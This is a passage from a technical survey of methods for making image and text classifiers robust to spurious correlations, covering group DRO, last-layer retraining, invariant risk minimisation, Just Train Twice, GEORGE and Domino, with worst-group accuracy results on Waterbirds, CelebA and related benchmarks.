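Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI. Only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so the shortcut helps on few examples and the network has to learn other features. Subsampling discards 96% of the data to remove a mild correlation. Reweighting has a similar effect if training stops early, because many examples have not been drawn yet. On average, *k* random draws with replacement from a group of *N* examples reach $N(1-(1-1/N)^k)$ different ones. In one epoch of balanced sampling on CelebA, about 40,700 draws, including repeats, go to women without blond hair and reach only 43% of those photographs.

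ERM scores about 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in Sagawa and colleagues'. Both teams tuned it for the worst group, but Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes, which may explain much of the difference. Some of the gains over ERM reported in other papers could come from weaker tuning of the baseline.

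Reweighting the classes to balance them beat ERM by 2.7 points, but subsampling them did worse than ERM, probably because subsampling can remove most of a rare group. For example, cutting the landbirds in Waterbirds to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

Subsampling groups has an advantage over reweighting them in networks that fit all their training data. Zhai and colleagues showed that weights can lose their effect in such networks. For a linear classifier trained without regularization on separable classes, the solution depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Subsampling can move the boundary by removing some of those examples. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for one class of linear classifiers, subsampling to balance the groups lowers worst-group error when the data have heavy tails.

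Large networks behaved similarly. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. Subsampling was also faster, taking about five minutes per epoch compared with 39 for group DRO.

Group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. Group DRO scored 80.5% when Idrissi and colleagues used group labels to choose settings, but only 65.6% when they used average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. ERM scored 73.5% with group labels used only in validation.

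### Retraining the last layer

If 224 images are enough to train a fairly robust Waterbirds classifier, much of what the network needs must already be there. These networks had trained on ImageNet beforehand. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, investigated whether a network that relies on the background still represents the bird. They trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s with ERM on several versions of Waterbirds, and tested them on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracies, in percent:

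| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The third network's training images from Waterbirds had no mismatched backgrounds, yet when backgrounds are removed it does almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. It could recognise the birds, but on ordinary images the background had more influence on its predictions. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for an image is close to the sum of its scores for the background alone and the bird alone.

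Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, changes only how the last layer weights this evidence. It treats the network as a feature extractor *e*, which turns an image into a vector, followed by a linear layer that computes class scores from the vector.

1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data. This needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the feature extractor.
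3. Take a small set of examples with group labels, such as the validation set, and subsample it until all groups are the same size. Call the result $\hat{D}$.
4. Fit a new last layer *w* to the frozen features by logistic regression:

$$\hat{w}=\arg\min_{w}\;\frac{1}{|\hat{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat{D}}\ell\big(w^{\top}e(x),y\big)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and its strength λ is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. They compared the result with published figures for group DRO (worst-group accuracy, in percent):

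| Dataset | ERM | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Deep feature reweighting fits parameters to the validation data, which group DRO uses only for tuning, but it does not need group labels for the training set. Retraining the last layer on examples already used in training worked less well than retraining it on held-out ones.

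The success of this method implies that the networks had learned the core feature but given it too little weight. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested the same idea on networks trained with different methods. On Waterbirds, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO 90.6%. Refitting the last layer changed these to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points after the refit. The refit did not improve the best group DRO models, except where it also helped a model adapt to newer satellite images. So group DRO seems to help mostly by finding good weights for the last layer.

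The same seems to be true of regularisation. Early stopping and strong penalties often improved worst-group accuracy before the refit but made little difference after it. Late in training, a network may give more weight to the spurious feature without losing its information about the core feature.

It is less clear where the core feature came from. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only a last layer. It reached 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they also trained the feature extractor on Waterbirds. A larger network reached 94% after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species. The researchers therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. On their other image datasets, training on the target data did improve the features.

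Some of the evidence from Kirichenko and colleagues does not depend on pretraining. They trained small networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a second object in the bottom half. The bottom object defined the class, and the top digit was the spurious attribute. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer could still recover the class accurately if the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. It could not do so for cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1, unless the two halves disagreed in 1% of the training images.

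A new last layer can only use what the frozen features contain. When shape and texture conflict, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies by shape in 21.4% of cases. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

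A developer could fit a new last layer on features from CLIP's frozen image encoder, since this requires only feature vectors and labels. But the new layer would have a fixed set of classes, so users could no longer define classes with prompts, and CLIP's text encoder would go unused.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Group labels require someone to name the spurious attribute. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz proposed in 2019, needs only data from several known environments, such as different hospitals. It looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across those environments. For example, hospital markings on X-rays may be linked to a disease more strongly in one hospital than in another, while the visible signs of the disease mean the same thing everywhere.

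*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) defines this precisely. A representation φ, which maps inputs to features, elicits an invariant predictor if a single classifier *w* on top of it achieves the lowest possible loss in every environment at once. IRM minimises the total loss subject to that condition, which *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) writes as

$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\;\sum_{e}L_e(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar{w}}L_e(\bar{w}\circ\varphi)\ \text{ for every environment } e$$

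The condition contains a separate optimisation problem for each environment, so in practice developers replace it with a penalty. In *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) the practical objective for a model *f* and *m* environments is

$$\min_{f}\;\sum_{e=1}^{m}\Big[R_e(f)+\alpha\,\big\lVert\nabla_{t}R_e(t\cdot f)\big|_{t=1}\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

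Here $R_e$ is the average loss in environment *e*, α sets the strength of the penalty, and *t*, which is fixed at 1 during training, multiplies the model's output. A nonzero gradient means that the loss in an environment would fall if the model were slightly more or less confident, so the classifier is not optimal for that environment.

For example, suppose the background matches the bird in 90% of the images in one environment and in 70% in another. A model that uses only the background and trains equally on both will be 80% confident in its predictions. With the logistic loss, the gradient is −0.14 in the first environment, where more confidence would reduce the loss, and +0.14 in the second, where less confidence would. The penalty is α times the sum of the squared gradients, or about 0.04α. A model that uses the bird, and is right equally often in both environments, can have a gradient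 of zero in each. IRM can detect a spurious correlation only if its strength varies between environments, so the background model would also incur no penalty if the background matched the bird in 80% of the images in both.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, the penalty leads to an approximately invariant model for linear classifiers with convex losses. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows how this can fail for more flexible models. In a simplified model of the data, it constructs a predictor that is invariant on nearly all the training data and has a penalty close to zero, but makes the same predictions as ERM everywhere else. In a new environment far from the training data, this predictor would rely on spurious features much as ERM does.

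### Comparisons with well-tuned ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020), two of IRM's four inventors, compared nine algorithms, including IRM, on seven image datasets, each with several environments. They hid one environment at a time, trained on the others, and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They trained 45,900 networks in all, counting repetitions and different hyperparameter settings. When they chose hyperparameters on validation data from the training environments, ERM averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO, with environments as groups, 65.5%. The best method averaged 67.2%.

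In one dataset, Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit is spuriously correlated with its label, and the strength of the correlation differs between environments. With settings chosen by validation on the training environments, ERM reached 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on data from the hidden environment, which a developer would not normally have, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. So IRM could find a better model, but validation on the training environments did not select it. In the other six datasets, the environments mostly differ in how the images look and probably reveal little about the label, so ERM's good results there are weaker evidence about spurious correlations.

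*Change is Hard*, a 2023 benchmark by Yuzhe Yang, Haoran Zhang, Dina Katabi and Marzyeh Ghassemi, covers subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of groups change between training and use. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender (April 2026), lists it among several independent benchmarks whose results were often mixed, with ERM sometimes matching or beating the specialised methods.

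### A 2026 comparison with scarce data

Delzer and Bender then tested group DRO and deep feature reweighting under harsher conditions than the earlier studies. They used nine image datasets, eight of which came in pairs with different group sizes. The images showed synthetic squares, celebrities' faces, tissue samples from two hospitals and ovarian follicles. Except for the follicles, each dataset had 800 training images, with only eight in each rare group, and 200 validation images, with only two in each rare group. For each dataset, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM and then tried to correct it.

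Delzer and Bender had to run deep feature reweighting on a balanced subset of the training images, usually 32 in all, because holding out other images would have changed the starting network for every method. They also applied group DRO to the already trained, biased network, although developers normally use it from the start of training.

They compared these with three methods based on explanations of a network's decisions:

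- P-ClArC estimates the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the spurious attribute, and projects it out.
- RR-ClArC estimates the same direction and fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits an image just enough to change the network's answer. If a teacher judges that the true class is still the same, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

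Test accuracies with correct group labels, averaged over the nine datasets, in percent:

| Method | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO, after training | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 47.9 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 63.4 |

Group DRO did better than deep feature reweighting in the worst group on seven datasets, but in the average over groups on only five. The explanation-based methods all had higher averages over groups, though P-ClArC did no better than group DRO in the worst group.

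This does not overturn the earlier results for deep feature reweighting. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was tiny and the last layer barely changed. On the follicles, the balanced set had 93 images per group, and the network started at 81.6% accuracy on it. Retraining the last layer then raised the average over groups from 72.5% to 82.7%, compared with 79.2% for group DRO. A low starting loss probably limited group DRO too, since it also started from the trained network.

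CFKD had the best average over groups on six datasets, but it had extra help from a teacher network that Delzer and Bender had trained on balanced data to stand in for a human expert. On one of the two tissue datasets, its worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The three methods based on explanations target the spurious attribute itself, whereas group DRO and deep feature reweighting only change the weight given to whole images. The better results of the explanation-based methods are some evidence that targeting the attribute helps, but the methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate that effect.

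Choosing settings was unreliable throughout. With only two validation images from a rare group, accuracy in that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that classifies 40% of the group correctly has a 16% chance of getting both images right, so a search over many settings can easily select one that did well by luck. On one of the CelebA datasets, validation accuracy was highest when P-ClArC was applied after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when it was applied after the sixth. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting were less affected because they have few settings to search. Idrissi and colleagues had found group labels most valuable in validation, but their value there depends on having enough rare examples to label.

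All the methods in the comparison except CFKD also need group labels to make the correction. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels by clustering heatmaps showing which parts of each image influenced the network. This gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and they had to draw the clusters by hand because automatic clustering almost never worked.

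## Finding groups from a model's errors

When a dataset has no group labels, a model's errors can help identify the groups. A network that relies on the background will mostly fail on images where the background is misleading, so its errors roughly indicate which images belong to the rare groups. Some methods use these errors to train a better model, while others cluster the misclassified images so that a person can inspect them.

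### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a procedure (JTT) with two rounds of ordinary training:

1. Train a first model with ERM for a limited number of epochs, *T*.
2. Run it on the training data and collect every example that it misclassifies. These form the error set *E*.
3. Train a second model with ERM on a dataset that contains each example in *E* λ times and every other example once.

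The second model therefore minimises

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;(x,y))\;+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x,y))$$

The first round has to be short because a network that fits all its training data makes no errors, which would leave *E* empty. If it is too short, the errors are only weakly related to the groups. On Waterbirds, the best results came with *T* between 40 and 60 epochs.

A model's errors can identify minority images poorly and still greatly increase the minority's share of the training weight. Suppose the first model misclassifies 180 of the 240 minority images in Waterbirds (those with a mismatched background) and 200 of the 4,555 majority images, so that more than half of the error set comes from the majority. With λ = 50, the minority images have a total weight of 180 × 50 + 60 = 9,060, and the majority images have 200 × 50 + 4,355 = 14,355. The minority's share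 of the weight rises from 5.0% to about 39%. If the error set had contained no majority images, the share would have been 67%.

The real error set was similarly mixed. It contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of the set compared with 1.2% of the training data. But about half of the set consisted of waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first model got these wrong because waterbirds of both kinds make up only 23% of the training images. Removing waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit on this dataset seems to come from correcting the imbalance between the classes. When the researchers swapped each image in the error set for a random one from the same group, accuracy barely changed, at 86%.

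Worst-group test accuracies, in percent:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

On average, JTT closes 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. It closes only about half of it on MultiNLI, where the errors are less informative about the groups. The worst group's share of the error set there was only 2.2 times its share of the training data, compared with 16 times on Waterbirds. The improvement on CelebA came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.6% to 88.0%.

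JTT's advantage, too, depends on the ERM baseline it is compared with. Idrissi and colleagues' more widely tuned ERM came within 1.5 points of JTT on Waterbirds and CelebA. JTT's advantage over the same baseline is larger on MultiNLI (5 points) and CivilComments (8 points).

Liu and colleagues also tried a form of DRO without groups, which at every step minimises the average loss of the examples that currently have the highest losses. It reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. The set of worst examples kept changing during training, and waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of it. JTT also did worse when its error set changed more often. Recomputing the set every 10 epochs gave 77.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 88.6% when it was recomputed every 50. The researchers could not explain why a fixed set works so much better.

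JTT needs group labels for validation but not for training. Liu and colleagues chose *T*, λ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, below ERM tuned for the worst group. On Waterbirds, only 119 labelled validation images worked as well as the full set, but half that number gave 76.0%. Delzer and Bender cite the JTT paper among those whose validation data covered the rare groups unusually well, which makes tuning easier.

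### Learning from Failure

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, had already used one network's difficulties to guide another, but trained the two at the same time. They observed that a spurious correlation does harm only if the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the core feature. In one experiment, they coloured images of handwritten digits so that each digit had its own usual colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained to recognise the digit was right on only 50.3% of test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to recognise the colour lost almost no accuracy. For the digit network, the loss on images with the usual colour fell to near zero before the loss on the exceptions started to fall.

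The method exaggerates this early preference in the first network. If *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, its loss is

$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

with *q* = 0.7 in the experiments. The gradient of this loss is the usual one multiplied by $p^q$. An example with *p* = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence, while one with *p* = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network trains with the ordinary loss, but each example has the weight

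$$W(x)=\frac{\ell_B(x)}{\ell_B(x)+\ell_D(x)}$$

where $\ell_B$ is the first, deliberately biased network's loss on the example and $\ell_D$ is the second network's. For instance, a waterbird on land with losses of 3.0 and 1.0 would have a weight of 0.75. A landbird on land with losses of 0.05 and 0.45 would have a weight of 0.10. Unlike JTT's error set, these weights change throughout training.

Learning from Failure raised accuracy on the unbiased test images from 35.3% to 63.4% when 99.5% of the training digits had their usual colour. Group DRO, which used the colour labels, reached 59.7%. On hair colour in CelebA, Learning from Failure raised accuracy averaged over the four groups from 70.3% to 84.2%, close to group DRO's 85.4%. Exaggerating the first network's bias was essential. When 99% of the training digits had their usual colour, accuracy was 74.0% with the exaggerated bias and 49.9%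 with the ordinary loss, which let the first network learn something about the digits as well.

Nam and colleagues say the only human knowledge their method needs is whether the model learns the spurious attribute first. Its performance also depends on how its settings are tuned. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA when they used group labels for validation, but only 44.1% and 24.4% when they tuned it for average accuracy. Work on visual question answering has similarly paired a model with a biased one that sees only the question.

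### Inferring environments

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) addressed the same problem for IRM, which needs known environments. The method reverses IRM's search by keeping a reference model fixed, usually one trained with ERM, and dividing the training images into the two environments that maximize that model's IRM penalty. A new model then trains on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

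In the earlier example, IRM could not detect a background shortcut when the background matched the bird in 80% of the images in both environments. Environment inference could pool those images and split them into matching and mismatched ones. The background model's confidence would then be far too low on the matching images and far too high on the mismatched ones, and its penalty would rise from zero to about 1.3α. Creager and colleagues prove that this split is the worst possible one for a model that uses only the spurious attribute.

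On Waterbirds, training with the inferred environments raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while group DRO with the true group labels reached 84.6%. The reference model worked better when it was not fully trained, probably because networks rely most on the background early in training.

These methods depend on the reference model relying on the spurious attribute. Creager and colleagues tested this with coloured digits by varying the share of deliberately wrong labels. With 25% of labels wrong, colour predicted the label better than shape did, and ERM relied on colour. The inferred environments then gave 68.4% accuracy on test data with the colour correlation reversed, slightly more than the 65.5% that IRM reached with the dataset's own environments. With fewer than 10% wrong, ERM relied on shape and did well, but environment inference failed, presumably because its split followed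 shape, the core feature, and the new model learned to ignore it. A developer without group labels would have trouble telling which feature the reference model relied on.

The method also uses some group labels in validation. On the toxic-comment data, Creager and colleagues tuned it by worst-group validation accuracy. Where they could, they reused settings earlier researchers had found for IRM and group DRO, and they call the results optimistic for this reason.

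### Clusters as substitute groups

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, looked for groups in a network's internal features instead of its errors. Their method, GEORGE, has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on the class labels.
2. Take the features from the layer before the last and reduce them to fewer dimensions. Then cluster the images of each class separately, with the number of clusters chosen automatically.
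3. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

The errors still matter indirectly. If two groups within a class had the same distribution of features, the network would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means the features at least partly separate the groups, and a larger gap means the groups are easier to separate.

GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA. Its clusters captured most of the rare images but mixed them with many others. One CelebA cluster contained at least 88% of the blond men, but they could make up as little as 14% of its images. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a separate network pretrained on a large image collection, the figure rose to 93%. Worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%, close to the 89.3% that group DRO reached with the true labels. On the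 other datasets the original features worked better, and the researchers had no automatic way to choose between the two sets of features.

GEORGE is the only one of these training methods that its developers tuned without any group labels. They selected models by accuracy on the worst cluster, which is informative but overestimates true worst-group accuracy. For the ERM network on Waterbirds, worst-cluster accuracy was 76.8%, compared with a true worst-group accuracy of 63.3% and an average accuracy of 97.3%. Still, GEORGE's results on Waterbirds and CelebA are both about 13 points higher than JTT's when JTT has no group labels for validation. This comparison is rough because the experiments were separate, but it suggests that JTT's lead in its own paper depends heavily on the labelled validation set.

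The clusters can be useful even when they do not improve the model. On a dataset of skin lesions, GEORGE did no better than ERM, but clustering showed that many benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, it also separated the benign lesions that had needed a biopsy. The network's overall score was 0.957 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.875 when the benign cases were limited to the biopsied lesions, which were harder to classify. A hospital that set its decision threshold from the overall score would misjudge how the model performs on these harder cases.

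### Domino and Distilling Model Failures

Later tools concentrated on this kind of diagnosis. The field calls it slice discovery, where a slice is a subset of the data that shares some attribute. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, look for slices in an image-text embedding space such as CLIP's. Each image has an embedding $z_i$, a true label $y_i$ and a prediction $\hat{y}_i$ from the classifier under examination. Domino fits a mixture model that maximises

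$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ is the *j*-th slice. The term for $z_i$ favours slices whose images look alike to CLIP, and the other two favour slices with the same kind of error, such as landbirds classified as waterbirds. The constant γ sets the balance. To describe a slice, Domino averages its image embeddings, subtracts the average for the class, and picks the phrase whose text embedding fits the difference best.

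Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew the failing slice, covering photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity. It found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the top-ranked phrase correctly named the slice in 41% of the settings with a spurious correlation.

For those cases, however, a much simpler method found the slices more accurately by grouping the photographs by true and predicted label, ignoring what they looked like. This makes sense when the shortcut is strong. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds that a background-reliant model misclassifies as landbirds are mostly those shown on land, so the type of error nearly identifies the group.

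Domino diagnoses image-only classifiers by using CLIP to sort and describe their images. The descriptions require text, but it is uncertain whether text helps with the sorting. With real trained image classifiers, CLIP's embeddings located slices no better than those of a good image-only network, although both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that biases in the embeddings could hide some kinds of error, which would be a particular concern if the model being examined were itself a version of CLIP.

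In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) replace the clusters with a direction. For each class, they train a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings to predict whether the original model will be right or wrong. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary runs from easy images to hard ones. They then compare this direction with candidate captions, representing each caption by the normalised difference $(c-r)/\lVert c-r\rVert$, where *c* is the caption's embedding and *r* is the embedding of a generic caption for the class. Subtracting *r* isolates what the caption adds.

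The main test used a model that judged whether faces in CelebA were old or young. Old men and young women were overrepresented in its training data. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those that the method flagged as likely errors. A second test used 20 broad classes, each with one type of image made rare, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The caption at the hard end of the direction named the rare type in 80% of the classes.

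Neither tool needs group labels to run, but the validation set in the CelebA test had equal numbers of each combination of age and gender, which required knowing the groups. The method also finds only one direction per class, so it could miss a second shortcut. The gain over looking at the model's errors can be small. For example, among chest X-rays without fluid around the lungs, images taken from front to back made up 38% of the total, 55% of the model's errors and 60% of the images the method flagged.

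Domino and GEORGE remain standard baselines for newer tools such as *CB-SLICE* (2026). *GH-ESD* (2025) combines a language model with a vision-language model to search for failures on individual objects within an image. Domino and similar tools were not designed to find such failures.

### What people see in a failing cluster

These tools are useful only if a person can turn a set of images into a correct statement about the model. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students with some machine learning experience. The model was a ResNet-18 trained to detect objects in everyday photographs, and the researchers had not planted any errors in it. The study compared sets of images chosen by Domino, by a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and at random from the model's errors. There were four sets per method for each of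 five objects, 60 in all.

Each student saw 12 sets, and three students saw each set. For each set, the students looked at the top 20 images, described a group on which the model did badly, and marked the images that fitted the description. The researchers then collected images that matched each description, and found enough to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was more than 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general.

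| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images fitting the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

People could usually find something that most of the images had in common. Domino and PlaneSpot both led to more correct descriptions than random errors did, but only Domino's improvement was statistically significant.

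Descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct. For Domino and PlaneSpot, 60% of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the tools select images with errors. If a model misses a few stop signs in snow, a tool may select only those images, and the user will conclude that the model fails in snow even if it detects most snowy stop signs.

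The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot, and their descriptions all differed for 30%. The study is small and covers one model, but it counts against the common practice of looking at a cluster, finding a theme and treating it as the model's weakness.

### From failing images to the feature responsible

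Spurious correlations make this task especially hard, because the feature responsible may be absent from the failing images. In Varma and colleagues' example, the model fails on butterflies without flowers. A cluster of those failures might show butterflies on leaves, gravel and people's hands. Someone looking at them would notice these backgrounds before the lack of flowers, and might reasonably conclude that the model has trouble with leaves.

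The other failing group, different animals with flowers, shows the flowers along with whatever tends to surround them, such as grass and sunlight. Comparing failures with successes helps. Jain and colleagues' direction runs from hard images to easy ones, and for butterflies the easy images would probably show flowers. But they would still be pictures of entire gardens, and the captions can name flowers only if someone has put them on the list of candidates.

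JTT and GEORGE can improve a model without identifying the feature responsible for its errors, since they only have to decide which images to emphasise. Someone who wants to know what the model has learned needs to identify that feature. Varma and colleagues later tested whether GEORGE, Domino and the method from Jain and colleagues could pick out the image regions responsible.

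## What whole-image methods leave undetermined inside the image

A label such as "waterbird" applies to a whole picture. ERM, group DRO and JTT all compute their losses from that label and the network's answer, so the loss for a given answer is the same whichever part of the picture led to it. This is the first of Varma and colleagues' two objections to earlier debiasing methods, and it describes the loss correctly. How much it matters depends on the training data, since using the background lowers the loss only when the background helps predict the label.

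### Why the loss cannot tell, and why that may not matter

Suppose every waterbird in a training set is on water and every landbird is on land. One network classifies images using only the bird, and another using only the background. If they are equally confident, they have the same loss on every image, so their average loss and their loss in every group are also the same. Reweighting these images therefore cannot favour the network that uses the bird.

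In Waterbirds, a network that classifies by background gets every image with a mismatched background wrong, so these images distinguish it from a network that classifies by the bird. They carry 5% of the weight in the training loss under empirical risk minimization (ERM). Balancing the groups raises their share to half, and the background then no longer predicts the label.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calculates the weight that logistic regression gives a spurious attribute in a simplified model of the data, where the core feature and the spurious attributes are independent of one another within each class. If an attribute agrees with the label with probability ρ, its weight is proportional to log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), which is 2.94 when ρ is 95% and zero when ρ is 50%. Alavi brings ρ to 50% by editing images at random, but balancing the groups would have the same effect in this model.

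High worst-group accuracy also limits how often a new background can change a network's prediction. In a task with two classes, if a new background changes the prediction for a bird, one of the two predictions must be wrong. So if a network is at least 90% accurate in every group, and the test data pair birds with backgrounds at random, swapping the backgrounds can change at most 10% + 10% = 20% of its predictions.

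This reply to the objection works only for attributes that someone has labelled. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found that many of ImageNet's training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on all the test images, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. A large CLIP model used zero-shot lost only 4.4 points overall, but its accuracy on cartons rose by 12 points, so it had also learned to associate the watermark with cartons. A developer who balanced ImageNet by background would have had no reason to balance it by watermark as well.

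Labelling more attributes soon produces too many groups. Sarridis and colleagues note that the number of groups is the number of classes multiplied by the number of values of each attribute. Two classes and *M* yes-or-no attributes give $2^{M+1}$ groups, which is 8 for two attributes and 2,048 for ten. With 2,048 groups, the Waterbirds training set would average 2.3 images per group. If ten independent attributes each matched the label 95% of the time, only about one image in ten trillion would have all ten conflict with its label.

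Even groups with a few images can be too small to help if the network memorises those images, which can happen under group DRO without strong penalties or early stopping.

### Accuracy and evidence in a fine-tuned CLIP

Yang and colleagues measured where a model's evidence came from as well as whether its answers were right. They fine-tuned two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with a larger transformer, ViT-L/14. They froze both encoders and trained only the projection layers, which map the encoders' outputs into the shared embedding space.

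Their own method begins by looking for spurious attributes. An object detector records which objects appear in each image, and for each class and object *s* the researchers compute

$$\delta(s)=\text{accuracy on images with }s\;-\;\text{accuracy on images without }s$$

A large difference suggests that the model relies on the object. It can also reflect a legitimate feature, such as the yellow of a taxi, so a person has to judge each case. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 62.1 points higher for baby pacifiers when the picture included a baby, and 45.2 points higher for can openers when it included a can.

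The second stage adds contrastive losses to CLIP's own. They all have the same form. For an example *i*, let *P* be the examples that should be close to it and *Q* those that should be far away:

$$-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\log\frac{e^{\langle z_i,z_p\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{p'\in P}e^{\langle z_i,z_{p'}\rangle/\tau}+\sum_{q\in Q}e^{\langle z_i,z_q\rangle/\tau}}$$

There are four versions:

- The contrastive image loss uses image vectors *z* and pulls together images of the same class.
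- The contrastive language loss does the same for captions, so different wordings for one class move closer together.
- The spurious image loss pulls together images from the same group, such as waterbirds on water, and pushes them away from other groups, including waterbirds on land.
- The spurious language loss does this with captions instead of images.

The main experiments used the first two with one of the spurious losses. The spurious image loss needs an attribute label for every training image, and the language version is meant for cases without such labels. The detector locates objects, but the method keeps only whether an image contains one, so it is still a whole-image method.

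To see what the models relied on, the researchers used Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the regions that raise the score of a chosen class. Let $M_y$ be the heatmap for class *y* and *B* a map of the box around the bird. Their overlap is

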